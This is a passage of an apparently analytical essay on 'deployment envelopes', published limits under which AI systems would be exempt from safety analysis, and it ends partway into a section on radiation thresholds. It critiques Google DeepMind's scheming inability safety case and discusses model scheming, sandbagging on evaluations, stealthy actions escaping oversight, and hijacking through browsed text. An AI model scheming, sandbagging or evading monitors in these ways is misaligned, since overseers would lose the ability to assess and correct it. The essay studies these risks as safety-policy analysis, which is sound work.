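# Deployment envelopes: publishing the limits within which an AI system needs no further safety analysis

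## What a deployment envelope is and what it would exempt

A deployment envelope is a published range of capability, compute and deployment settings within which the developer of an AI system does not have to do any further safety analysis. If a system falls inside the range, the developer confirms and records a few facts about it, then releases the system. If it falls outside, the developer has to work out in full how the system could cause severe harm. Envelopes are attractive because most AI systems probably could not cause such harm, and studying every one closely would take expert time away from the few that could.

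"Deployment envelope" is not an established term in AI governance. The closest existing idea comes from automated driving, where engineers state the conditions a car is designed for before they judge its safety, because a car that copes with a highway in clear weather may not cope with city streets or a storm. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed doing the same for general-purpose AI models, since nobody can assess a model's risks across every conceivable use. Khlaaf called the stated conditions an "operational envelope" and treated them as the starting point for a risk assessment. A deployment envelope also describes conditions of use, but its purpose is to show where no further assessment is needed.

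### Safety analysis, safety cases and deployment settings

Safety analysis examines how a system could cause severe harm, how likely that is and whether the safeguards are sufficient. It is an engineering term. Electropedia's *safety analysis* (2014), an entry in an online technical vocabulary, defines it for the nuclear field as a "set of technical examinations to assess hazards" and the arrangements against them. In an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) manual for nuclear fuel facilities, analysts assess the hazards, choose the events that could start an accident, define an acceptable outcome and follow each chain of events to its consequences. For an AI model, the hazards might be help with a biological weapon or with an attack on a power grid.

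A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four parts: objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope, which sets the conditions under which the argument holds. In the paper's illustrative sketch, the objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people below one in ten million. The sketch allows for some further training and a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools). If the system changes beyond that allowance, the developer has to write a new case. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until the argument is convincing, whereas a deployment envelope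 presumes that any system within its limits is safe.

This work takes a lot of labor. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six outsiders reviewed it, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the review alone took about four person-months. The safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Buhl and colleagues, writing about "catastrophic" risk, have in mind tens of thousands of deaths. An envelope drawn for harm on that scale could be much too wide for the smaller harms the reviewers counted as severe.

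The deployment setting covers who can use a system, what tools, network access and permissions it has, how many copies there are, and whether its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) are public. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the research organisation Apollo Research, divides much of this into context, affordances and permissions. Context is what the system is used for and the environment it is used in. For example, a model that transliterates archive documents for an army carries a different risk from one inside the same army's targeting system. Affordances are the resources and opportunities a system has to affect the world, such as a web connection, and permissions are what it is allowed to do with them. A system might have access to a social media site but lack permission to post.

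A vaguely worded deployment envelope can undermine the rest of the analysis. The Google DeepMind case covered "internal deployment", and the reviewers could not tell whether that included all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Android and Gmail.

### Triggering safeguards, triggering analysis, ending analysis

AI policies use thresholds for different purposes. A capability threshold triggers safeguards. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls the underlying promise an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place, and the company delays deployment until they are. Developers have usually done a good deal of analysis on a model below such a threshold, because they determine that it is below by testing it.

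A screening threshold triggers further analysis of any model that exceeds it. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung call compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, but one that developers can measure and forecast early. They would use it only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) takes the same position and warns against choosing safeguards based on compute alone. Regulators can use such a filter to decide which models to examine first, but a model below the threshold is not necessarily safe.

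Publishing a deployment envelope is a much stronger claim than setting a capability threshold. No further safety analysis is needed inside the envelope, so someone must already have established that everything inside it is safe enough. Koessler and colleagues report that in British nuclear safety, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. A capability threshold resembles the higher figure, while the edge of an envelope should resemble the lower one. A developer who reused a capability threshold as the edge would lose the safety margin between the two, which is a factor of 100 in the nuclear case.

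Some limits that end analysis already exist in AI, at least in partial form. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, would count models well behind the frontier as safe to deploy as long as they meet three conditions. Google DeepMind applies something similar between tests. According to the external reviewers, the published fact sheet for Gemini 2.5 Pro assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold for a dangerous capability, models developed before the next regular round of testing also lack that capability. The reviewers were reasonably uneasy about this, because a model's awareness of its own situation and some of the abilities behind stealth also make it a better product, so the developer is working to build capabilities that would make the assumption false. They wanted the safety case to state what observed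 behaviour would invalidate it. Such a statement is an exit condition, which specifies a change that ends an exemption and makes full analysis necessary again.

Many frameworks scale the analysis to the hazard rather than waive it. The IAEA manual recommends a "graded approach". The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, calls for scrutiny in proportion to risk and does not make companies repeat assessments that still apply. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) sorts AI agents by the actions they can carry out on their own, so that low-risk ones get "a lighter touch". A system within a deployment envelope gets no further analysis, so no later study would catch a mistake in where the limits were set.

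### Why the exemption belongs to a model and a setting together

Compute is the first of the three dimensions a developer knows, often before training starts. Comparing models from different dates requires adjusting compute for better algorithms, and the adjusted figure is called effective compute. Capability can be measured only once there is a model to test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Much of the difficulty is in telling whether a model has "tried", because a model that fails a test may pass with different prompts, extra training or more tools. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a capability unless testers have made a serious effort to bring out the most it can do, which is called elicitation. The Carnegie Endowment primer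 adds that most tests are easier than the dangerous task itself, and that developers can keep a safety margin by acting while a model is still some way short of the dangerous capability. The setting is the last dimension to be known, and customers keep changing it after release.

An exemption for a model alone would not stay valid, because what a model can do depends on what it is connected to. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, distinguishes absolute capabilities (what a system could do with any conceivable resources), contextual capabilities (what it can do now with the resources it has) and reachable capabilities (what it could do with resources it can obtain from its current situation). In the paper's example, GPT-4 may fail to add two six-digit numbers, but with a web browser it can find a calculator. Instructions can also add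 capabilities, so a model with no hacking ability may gain some if its system prompt includes the manual for attack software.

An exemption based on the setting alone also fails, because a stronger model can do more with the same browser. Access sometimes matters more than ability. The reviewers of the Google DeepMind case pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty configuration update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and to Knight Capital in 2012, when an erroneous code release sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither incident required covert skill. Both resulted from privileged access to live systems and the failure of ordinary controls, which tests of dangerous capabilities don't measure.

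The simplest envelope sets each limit independently, with a cap on compute, a cap on test scores and a fixed list of permitted settings. It has to be safe even when the most capable model it admits runs in the loosest setting it admits. Its designers can therefore keep every limit tight, or they can let the limits trade off, for example by permitting a higher score for models that have no network access. Trading off would exempt more harmless systems, but the rules would be harder to write and check. If a model's weights are public, anyone who holds them can strip out its trained refusals and attach whatever tools they like, so its setting is in effect the loosest possible and only the limits on compute and capability still constrain it.

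How much weight each dimension should carry is debatable. *The Loss of Control Playbook* finds no consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of human control, how much of each would be dangerous, or how they combine. It therefore recommends restricting context, affordances and permissions now. It also expects commercial and strategic pressure to loosen those restrictions over time, so the dimension that is easiest to act on today may well be the least durable.

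### The envelope as a screening test

An envelope works like a medical screening test, using a simple check to determine which systems need a full safety analysis. It can wrongly exempt a dangerous system (a false negative) or send a harmless one to full analysis (a false positive).

Suppose developers release 1,000 systems and 10 of them are dangerous in their intended settings. The screen catches 90% of the dangerous ones and flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50 systems.

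| | Full analysis | Exempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 50 | 940 | 990 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Only about 15% of the flagged systems are dangerous, which will annoy the developers of the other 50. It matters more that one of the 941 systems nobody studies further is dangerous.

The envelope is worthwhile as long as H is less than 941 × A, where A is the cost of a full analysis and H is the expected harm, per missed dangerous system, that a full analysis would have prevented. If an analysis cost $1 million (an invented figure), the break-even harm would be $941 million, slightly under the $1 billion that the reviewers of the Google DeepMind case set as the threshold for severe financial loss. Full analyses also miss things, which weakens the case for insisting on them. The same reviewers found substantial gaps in the argument they examined. But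 if the plausible harm runs to tens of billions of dollars, the envelope does not look worthwhile unless the screen is far better than 90%.

The result also depends on how common dangerous systems are. If 100 of the 1,000 were dangerous, the same screen would miss 10, and about one exempt system in 87 would be dangerous instead of one in 941. An envelope can therefore become less safe as dangerous systems become more common, even if its text stays the same.

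The 90% figure is the hardest to establish. Doctors can check a screening test against patients who turn out to have the disease, but there is no comparable set of confirmed cases for AI systems that cause harm on this scale. Anyone who proposes an envelope therefore has to support the figure indirectly, for instance with an inability argument, which is an argument that a system is safe because it cannot cause the harm in question.

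### A customer-service model

In a hypothetical example, a developer has built a model that answers a retailer's customers about their orders. The published envelope in this example covers models that took less than 10²⁴ operations of effective compute to train, score under 30% on tests of weapons and hacking skills, and run with private weights, no internet access and no means of executing code. This model took 4 × 10²³ operations and scored 12% after testers tried hard to raise its score. It can look up an order in one database, and staff issue any refunds. The model is within every limit, so the developer files the figures and does not have to analyze severe harm any further. The developer must still deal with wrong answers, privacy and consumer law, which the envelope does not cover.

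Eight months later, customers keep asking where their parcels are, and the retailer requests a browsing tool so that the model can check couriers' websites. The weights, compute and old test scores are unchanged, but with the tool, the model could send requests to any site. Its reachable capabilities, as Sharkey and colleagues call them, would then include whatever those sites offer, such as an email account, a service that runs code, or rented computers. The model would also read text written by strangers, some of which may contain instructions meant to hijack it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a deployment may gain tools or responsibilities after its first evaluation, which leaves the earlier findings incomplete. The browsing tool breaches the limit on internet access, so the exemption lapses before the tool goes live, and the developer must do a full analysis of the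 model with the browser attached.

A simpler option than an open browser is a tool that accepts a tracking number and returns a delivery date from one courier, which would satisfy most customers. Whether this tool stays inside the envelope depends on how the envelope defines internet access. A careless definition could require a full analysis of a date lookup, or exempt an open browser because it is labelled a parcel tool. Sharkey and colleagues would audit any decision that expands a system's affordances, whereas an envelope would clear some of those expansions in advance. The disagreement is about how far anyone can trust a list written beforehand.

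A change of model is easier to overlook. Lee, Zhu and colleagues note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that many applications run on models that another company maintains and may update outside the application owner's control. Such an update could take the model past the capability limit even if the retailer changed none of its settings. An envelope therefore needs exit conditions on all three dimensions and someone responsible for monitoring them.

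### Who sets the limits, and whether to publish them

People disagree about whether developers should publish such limits and who should set them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that already publish policies on how they evaluate their models for severe risks and what protections they apply. An envelope would add a public statement of when a company may stop analyzing a system's safety. Outsiders could then check the limits, and small developers without safety teams could rely on them. But publication would also show everyone how to stay just inside the limits, and any error in them would affect everyone who used them.

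Developers know their own systems best, which is a reason to let them set the envelope, but they also gain from a wide one. Buhl and colleagues count the use of developers' expertise among the strengths of safety cases. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the "most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds, though they want companies to start experimenting with thresholds at once, and they warn that thresholds may reward artificially low risk estimates. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes requiring developers of high-risk AI to show that their activities keep risks below thresholds set by a regulator. An envelope could fit that scheme only if someone showed this once for a whole class of systems and the result then applied to each new system in the class.

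Google DeepMind has written that whether a harm is severe "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" but one for society. The external reviewers replied that, without a social consensus, the company still has to say what scale of harm its safety case covers. Anyone drawing a deployment envelope would face the same difficulty. A company can't set the envelope's limits while it waits for society to name an acceptable risk, but if it doesn't wait, it decides for other people how much risk they will bear.

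## Arguments from which an envelope can be derived

Anyone who publishes an envelope has to explain where its numbers come from. A limit on how often people may use a system could be derived from the amount of harm people will tolerate, and a limit on training compute from the compute used to train a model known to be dangerous. Comparison with an already analysed model could limit how far a new model may differ from it. An inability argument, which is an argument that a model is not capable of causing the harm in question, could limit test scores. An envelope could combine all four, but each relies on at least one step that is hard to defend.

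### Tolerable harm

Suppose people use a class of systems N times a year, and each use has a probability p of causing a severe event. The expected number of severe events a year is then N × p, which must stay below a tolerable yearly rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication to turn test results into an expected number of failures after release. It assumes that uses are independent and conditions fixed, and presents the result as a first approximation that leaves out correlated, adaptive and adversarial behaviour. The multiplication still works when failures are correlated, as long as p is the true average over all uses. But tests can't reveal that average if, for example, somebody posts a working jailbreak online a month after release and p jumps.

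To estimate p, the probability of a severe event in one run, testers run the system n times and count severe events. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if testers see none, they can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n.

Suppose a system is used a billion times a year and people would tolerate one severe event per 1,000 years. Then p can be at most 10⁻³ divided by 10⁹, or 10⁻¹², and demonstrating that takes about 3 × 10¹² clean tests. A laboratory running a thousand tests a second would need about 95 years. A million clean tests would justify only about 333 uses a year. The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses a limit of one in ten million a year, which would multiply the required tests by 10,000.

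These figures apply when the tester sees no failures. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which is about testing AI systems against a statistical model of their operating conditions, uses a standard confidence interval for cases where some failures occur. If the true failure rate is half the permitted rate, its formula implies that the example above would need about 7.7 × 10¹² tests.

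Engineers in other fields have long faced this problem. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes that systems capable of severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around 10⁻⁹. No known method can demonstrate this through black-box testing alone, which examines only a system's inputs and outputs.

Better statistics can reduce the number of tests somewhat. An ordinary test records only whether each query produced a harmful answer, but a query that was refused in the test may still produce one time in a thousand a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated this probability for each query and found that the highest values rise predictably as the number of queries grows. They fitted a line through the ten highest values in a small test set and extended it to larger deployments.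 When they forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of their misuse forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true figure. In a broader set of trials that forecast the risk from the single most dangerous query, 72% came that close, and 34% were too low, which is worse for safety than being too high.

The forecasts worked across up to three orders of magnitude. If the method held at much larger scales, which is a big assumption, it would reduce the number of tests from 3 × 10¹² to about 3 × 10⁹. The attackers in the misuse experiments also didn't adapt to the model's answers, whereas real attackers change their approach when it fails, and the test queries came from the same distribution as the simulated deployment.

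Testers also have to worry about failures they haven't thought of. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed a rule for when to stop testing. After every session, the tester computes an upper bound on the chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure, and can stop once the bound is low enough. They tried the rule on about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions, whose failures they had sorted into 538 categories. It took 3,045 sessions on average to show, at 95% confidence, that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%.

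Thirty tests without a failure would be enough for a 10% bound under the 3/n rule. The number is much higher here partly because new kinds of failure kept turning up, and partly because a tester who checks the result repeatedly needs a stricter bound than one who checks once. Testers can reduce human labour by using more machine time. When an imperfect automatic judge did most of the labelling, the number of fully verified labels fell to 896, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943. Most of these failures were presumably mundane, so the figures provide little direct evidence about catastrophes, but 10% is still eleven orders of magnitude above 10⁻¹².

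The method of Li and colleagues also requires test sessions to be independent draws from the distribution of real use. Testers don't need to know that distribution, but if they draw from a different one, they need to know how the two differ. That condition is hard for an envelope to meet, because it has to cover systems that haven't been built yet, for customers who aren't yet known.

If testing alone can't establish p, the obvious approach is to split it into factors. Suppose, using invented figures, that one use in ten million is a serious attempt at mass harm, and that one in a thousand attempts that receive useful help succeeds because of that help. Even if the model helps with 1% of serious attempts, p is then only 10⁻¹². About 300 tests on harmful requests could support that 1% figure if the model gave no useful help in any of them, and any laboratory can run that many.

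But the answer now depends mostly on the other two factors, which come from somebody's judgment about terrorists and criminals. An error of a factor of 100 in either one makes the answer wrong by the same factor, so this is the weakest step of the derivation. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) decided against a numerical risk threshold for a similar reason. They write that nobody can currently evaluate such thresholds reliably for frontier AI, and that connecting test scores to one would suggest more rigour than there is.

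An envelope that claimed to guarantee one event per 1,000 years would probably not be credible, but the calculation is still useful for comparing settings. For the same expected harm, a tool with 10,000 uses a year can have a p 100,000 times higher than a tool with a billion uses a year. Developers can also count uses directly, so a cap on uses may be the most defensible limit this derivation can supply.

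### A compute limit

The second approach starts from a model that is known to be hazardous and works backwards to a training run small enough to exempt. The limit is

C = H / (g × aᵀ)

where H is the training compute of the smallest model known to be hazardous and g is the gain from later enhancements, expressed as the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. The yearly rate of algorithmic progress is a, meaning how many times less compute a developer needs each year for the same result, and T is the number of years for which the limit is valid. The division by aᵀ is there because a model trained on the last day before the limit expires benefits from all the progress made since somebody set it.

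Assume that H is 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), that enhancements are worth a factor of 10, that progress is threefold a year and that the limit is valid for one year. The limit is then 10²⁶ divided by 30, or about 3 × 10²⁴. From the chip speed given in *Training Compute Thresholds*, this corresponds to about 17,500 of Nvidia's A100 processors running for a week at their full rated speed. With sixteenfold progress, the limit falls to about 6 × 10²³. A longer period of validity widens the gap:

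| Assumed progress per year | Limit valid for one year | Limit valid for two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.9 × 10²² FLOP |

The rate of progress is hard to measure, and after two years these two guesses give limits that differ by a factor of 28. The limit should therefore expire quickly. Stating it in effective compute would avoid guessing future progress, but then somebody would have to measure actual progress each time a developer wanted to use the envelope.

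The factor of 10 for enhancements is in the middle of the range published in *Training Compute Thresholds*, which puts the gain from fine-tuning and similar improvements at up to the equivalent of 5 to 20 times the training compute. Using 20 would halve the limit, and using 5 would double it. According to the same paper, fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the compute of the main training run, and the paper recommends leaving it out of the count because it adds so little to the total. That is sensible for a threshold that triggers further analysis, because the analysis will detect the added capability. Inside an envelope no further analysis follows, so the factor g has to cover everything that the compute count misses.

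The gain also varies. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) expects estimates of it to rise as researchers find new enhancements and refine old ones, and proposes tracking the rate of increase to design safety buffers. It also notes that a single enhancement often helps with only a narrow set of tasks, so it's unclear how broad the gain becomes when someone combines several. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' policies, adds that users can often improve reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, just by paying for more computation at the time of use. A developer who sets g from today's price of computation could find it too low a year later if the price falls.

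A model can also remain in use after the limit expires. A developer might release a model on the last day of the envelope's year, and customers might keep improving it for five more years. The factor g therefore has to cover the model's whole working life, not just the year in which the limit applies. If the weights are public, that life has no definite end, so a compute limit for such models probably needs a much larger margin.

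The weakest step is estimating H. The smallest model *known* to be hazardous may be much bigger than the smallest hazardous one, especially if testers spend most of their time on the largest models. Suppose somebody trains a small model on specialised biological data and nobody tests it for weapons-related skills. It could be dangerous at 10²⁵ FLOP while the official value of H remains at 10²⁶, which would make every limit in the table ten times too high. *Training Compute Thresholds* concedes that certain low-compute models could pose significant risks and would leave some of them to other rules. An envelope based on compute would have to exclude specialised models by name, or at least require evidence about the training data.

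An argument of this form also requires that at least one hazardous model exists and that someone has recognised it as hazardous. Until then, H has no value, and a cautious designer has to start instead with models that analysts have examined and found to be safe.

### Comparison with a reference model

A developer might argue that its new model is so similar to one that has already passed a full analysis that a second analysis would just repeat the first. This argument requires that the earlier model was acceptably safe in a stated setting, that the new model is no more dangerous, and that the new setting is at least as restrictive. In many cases these conditions will hold, and analysing every minor update from scratch would waste time.

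Lee and colleagues point out that developers often evaluate AI systems by comparing them with existing human or automated systems that nobody formally certified. The developers then infer safety from a result like "no worse than baseline", although they could not deduce it from established facts about the baseline. For example, finding that a new model gives no more help with explosives than last year's model is reassuring only if somebody established that last year's model was safe. A year without a known disaster is some evidence of that, but a year is short compared with the 1,000 years in the earlier example.

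Comparing a new model with a reference model that passed a full analysis can still give the wrong result, because the comparison may leave out why the reference model passed. Suppose the reference model can explain how to make a nerve agent, but a filter blocks such requests, the company monitors accounts, and the weights are private. Analysts conclude that the whole system is safe enough. A second developer then builds a model with identical test scores and releases it without the filter. The second model is dangerous, but a comparison of capabilities shows no difference between the two.

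An envelope can therefore be based on the verdict on a reference model only if it also requires whatever that verdict relied on. If the reference passed because it lacked a dangerous ability even with all its safeguards off, similar test scores can reasonably justify exempting a similar model. If the reference passed because of its safeguards, the new system needs the same safeguards and evidence that they work on the new model. Gathering that evidence would be a large part of a full analysis, so reference models that passed because of safeguards are a poor basis for an exemption.

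The other problem is drift. Suppose the envelope exempts any model that is at most 10% more capable than its predecessor. After ten exempt steps of 10% each, the latest model is about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) as capable as the last one analysed. Comparing each model with the last fully analysed one prevents this. A second 10% step would then require a full analysis, because the new model would be 21% more capable than the one analysed.

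Measurement error makes limits on small capability increases hard to enforce. On a test with 200 questions where two models both score near 50%, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 5 percentage points, the same size as a 10% improvement on a score of 50%. A model that really is 10% more capable will therefore quite often look equal to its predecessor, and sometimes worse. An envelope could require much longer tests, or it could count the upper end of the error range as the model's score. The second option is easier for whoever writes the rule and gives developers a reason to pay for longer tests.

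I think the weakest step here is a more basic one, the assumption that a 10% rise in a score means a 10% rise in danger. An attack with five stages fails if the model can complete only four of them, so a small improvement on the fifth may turn a useless assistant into a useful one. The external reviewers of the Google DeepMind case make a similar point about updates in general. They say that safety evidence for one version does not guarantee the safety of a slightly changed version unless the developer controls changes and repeats the relevant tests.

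### Inability arguments and the cyber template

An inability argument doesn't need a reference model or a tolerable rate, but the claimed inability must hold even without safeguards. *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, observes that people implicitly make this argument whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe. The institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote a template that makes the argument explicit for cyberattacks, and Goemans and colleagues set it out in full.

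The template begins with the claim that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into smaller claims that test results can support. It separates familiar kinds of attack from new ones. For the familiar kinds, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. The developer has to test at least the easiest of them, on the theory that a system that can't help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with difficult ones.

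In the example, a person with technical skills but no security training tries to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the system does not raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. To avoid testing this on real infrastructure, the template uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. Ideally, non-experts and apprentices would also attempt the exercises, so that the developer knows which score corresponds to which skill level.

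The developer must then show that the tests revealed what the model can do. The testers may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have deliberately underperformed, which is known as sandbagging. In the most demanding cases, testers following the template should give the model tools, fine-tune it and keep improving their prompts until the results stop improving. Even these efforts could miss some abilities, because a hostile state, for example, may have a private database of software vulnerabilities to train on. The template therefore recommends conservative thresholds to allow for abilities the testers failed to find.

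One could turn this into an envelope by publishing the exercises, the required elicitation effort and a maximum score some distance below the apprentice level. The list of attackers and targets and the scores of human apprentices could largely be reused across models, since they depend little on any particular model. Elicitation carries over badly, because the prompts and tools that work best for one model may do little for another. A fixed elicitation procedure would therefore slowly go out of date, and its scores would make models look safer as it did.

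The "easiest risk models" step is also questionable. It assumes that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI systems, but AI models' skills are uneven. A model might fail an exercise that any apprentice can do, yet be able to search a million lines of code for one rare type of flaw. An envelope should probably set limits on several kinds of task rather than rely on the simplest.

For new kinds of attack, the template has no inability argument, because developers can't test for attacks that nobody has imagined. It relies instead on monitoring after release, a promise to revise the safety case and a plan for taking the system offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm might arrive faster than the monitors can respond, that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product, and that nobody can effectively withdraw a model once its weights are public.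 A designer who bases an envelope on this argument can therefore waive further analysis only if monitoring continues, and has no obvious way to include open-weight models.

The argument also depends on many claims all being true. The template treats each claim as true once the developer has supported it, but its authors suggest that attaching probabilities would be more accurate. If an argument needed eight independent claims and each were 95% likely to be true, the conclusion would hold with a probability of only about 66%, which is much too low for catastrophic risks. However, a false claim only removes one reason to believe the model is safe, without making it dangerous, and for a very weak model there will be plenty of other reasons.

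The AI Security Institute considers the template a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, but expects confidence in it to decline as scores approach the threshold. Near the threshold, small errors in the tests or in the threshold itself can change the conclusion. An envelope doesn't need to cover these borderline cases, which can go to full analysis. Inability arguments work best for the models an envelope most needs to cover, provided the envelope's edge is far enough from the threshold. Under the template, the developer judges how far is enough.

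### Google DeepMind's scheming case

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro applies an inability argument to a frontier model. According to the external reviewers, the company argued that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it had at least a basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans. The company reasoned that ordinary oversight stops less skilled employees from doing severe damage. It ran five evaluations of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and concluded that the model didn't have the abilities needed to cause such harm.

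The April 2026 review used Assurance 2.0, a method for checking whether any credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. The six reviewers tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the natural bias of people who write their own safety cases. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts. Then they modelled the system, worked out ways it could cause harm, checked each step of the argument and built counterarguments against its main supports.

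The undefined setting also affected the tests. The case did not make clear whether the "model" included its memory, tools and surrounding software. The reviewers wrote their own description of a realistic internal system with 11 components, including a memory store, a tool gateway, safety monitors and a human who approves actions. The evaluations tested only the language model, but the other components can make up for what it lacks. For example, the model can learn about its situation from internal documents in its prompt, and a series of harmless-looking actions can escape notice even if the model has no special talent for stealth.

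The case also gave no measurable condition for when it would stop applying, though it extended informally to "immediate successors" within four months. The reviewers had in mind exit conditions such as a model update, a jump in capability or a wider deployment. An envelope copied from this case would have had no clear end or boundary.

The reviewers cited the CrowdStrike outage and the Knight Capital losses as counterexamples to the claim about human oversight. Neither accident required stealth, so a hostile system with the same access may not need exceptional stealth to do similar damage. The CrowdStrike example seems persuasive, since estimated losses in the United Kingdom alone were $2 billion or more. The Knight Capital example is weaker than the reviewers suggest, because the losses were less than half of their $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The premise was about what oversight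 prevents, so although a defender of the case could object that an accident isn't scheming, that objection doesn't defend it.

The test results provided less support than one would expect from the number of tests. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on one problem, in which the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests gave the claim much support, and two others counted weakly against it. The reviewers concluded that the evidence moderately supported the narrow claim that the model does poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the abilities that matter in real use. The company also hadn't ruled out sandbagging.

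Google DeepMind clarified the meaning of its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The published review includes no response from the company to the criticisms. A reasonable defence is that the case may have been a research exercise. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had relied on it for a deployment decision, and they judged it by the stricter standard that such a decision would require. They also praised it as unusually explicit compared with most public justifications, and attributed its gaps to the state of the field rather than to the company.

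An envelope built on this kind of argument would need better evidence than the Google DeepMind case had, because that case concerned a single model available for examination, whereas an envelope would clear models its designers had never seen. An envelope would have the advantage that its designers could restrict it to models that fail even easy versions of the tests and have no privileged access to live systems, so setting the threshold for dangerous stealth exactly right would matter far less.

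### When an analysis costs more than the harm it averts

A developer could also argue for an exemption on cost alone, and concede that the systems in question might be dangerous. By the same break-even reasoning as in the screening example, an analysis of a single system is worth paying for if

A < q × d × L

where A is its cost, q is the probability that the system would cause severe harm without it, d is the chance that the analysis finds the problem and prevents the harm, and L is the size of the loss. When the right-hand side is smaller than A, the money would do more good elsewhere.

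At an assumed $20,000 per person-month, the four person-months of the Google DeepMind review cost $80,000. If d is 50% and L is $1 billion, the review pays for itself when q is above about one in 6,250. A full analysis also includes the developer's own testing and writing, so it might cost ten times as much, which would raise the break-even value of q to about one in 625. For a loss of $100 billion, that value would fall to one in 62,500. q is plausibly below all three figures for a customer-service model with a single database lookup, but plausibly not for a coding agent with access to a cloud provider's production systems.

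The wage bill also leaves out the scarcity of competent reviewers. This scarcity is the best economic argument for envelopes, and the argument holds even if the large developers can afford any wage bill.

The weak point of this argument is the estimate of q. Estimating how likely a system is to cause severe harm is a large part of a safety analysis, so a developer who skips the analysis because q is low has assumed part of the answer. The estimate has to come from somewhere else, such as full analyses of a random sample of systems in the same class. The first few of these analyses are worth much more than the formula implies, because their results apply to every later system in the class.

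The developer pays for the analysis, but most of a billion-dollar loss may fall on other people. A developer that counts only its own share of L will conclude that analysis isn't worth its cost in many cases where the full loss would justify it. So whoever sets the envelope should use the full loss.

Finally, a short expert reading is sometimes an option between a full analysis and none. On first reading the case, the external reviewers had together already noted doubts about many of the problems they later worked out in detail. The more experienced reviewers noted more of them. The reviewers write that, with closer contact between the two sides, one option would have been to reject the case quickly on those early grounds and ask for the missing information. If a few days of expert reading can catch a good share of the problems that four person-months would catch, a system has to be very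 safe before skipping even that reading makes economic sense.

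## Quantity thresholds in radiation, food and chemical safety

Regulators of radioactive material, food packaging and industrial chemicals have published quantities below which a company can skip some or all safety analysis. They derived the radiation and packaging limits from a tolerable level of harm, a method that works badly for AI. The main American rules on industrial chemicals rely on lists of substances, and accidents have exposed gaps in those lists.

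### A trivial yearly dose

The IAEA's criterion for exempting a radioactive source is that nobody should receive more than about 10 microsieverts a year from it. The sievert measures radiation dose according to the harm it does to the body, and natural sources give most people two or three thousand microsieverts a year. IAEA guidance also allows up to 1,000 microsieverts a year from situations that may arise only occasionally. The criterion covers planned uses of radiation, not accidents that have already happened.

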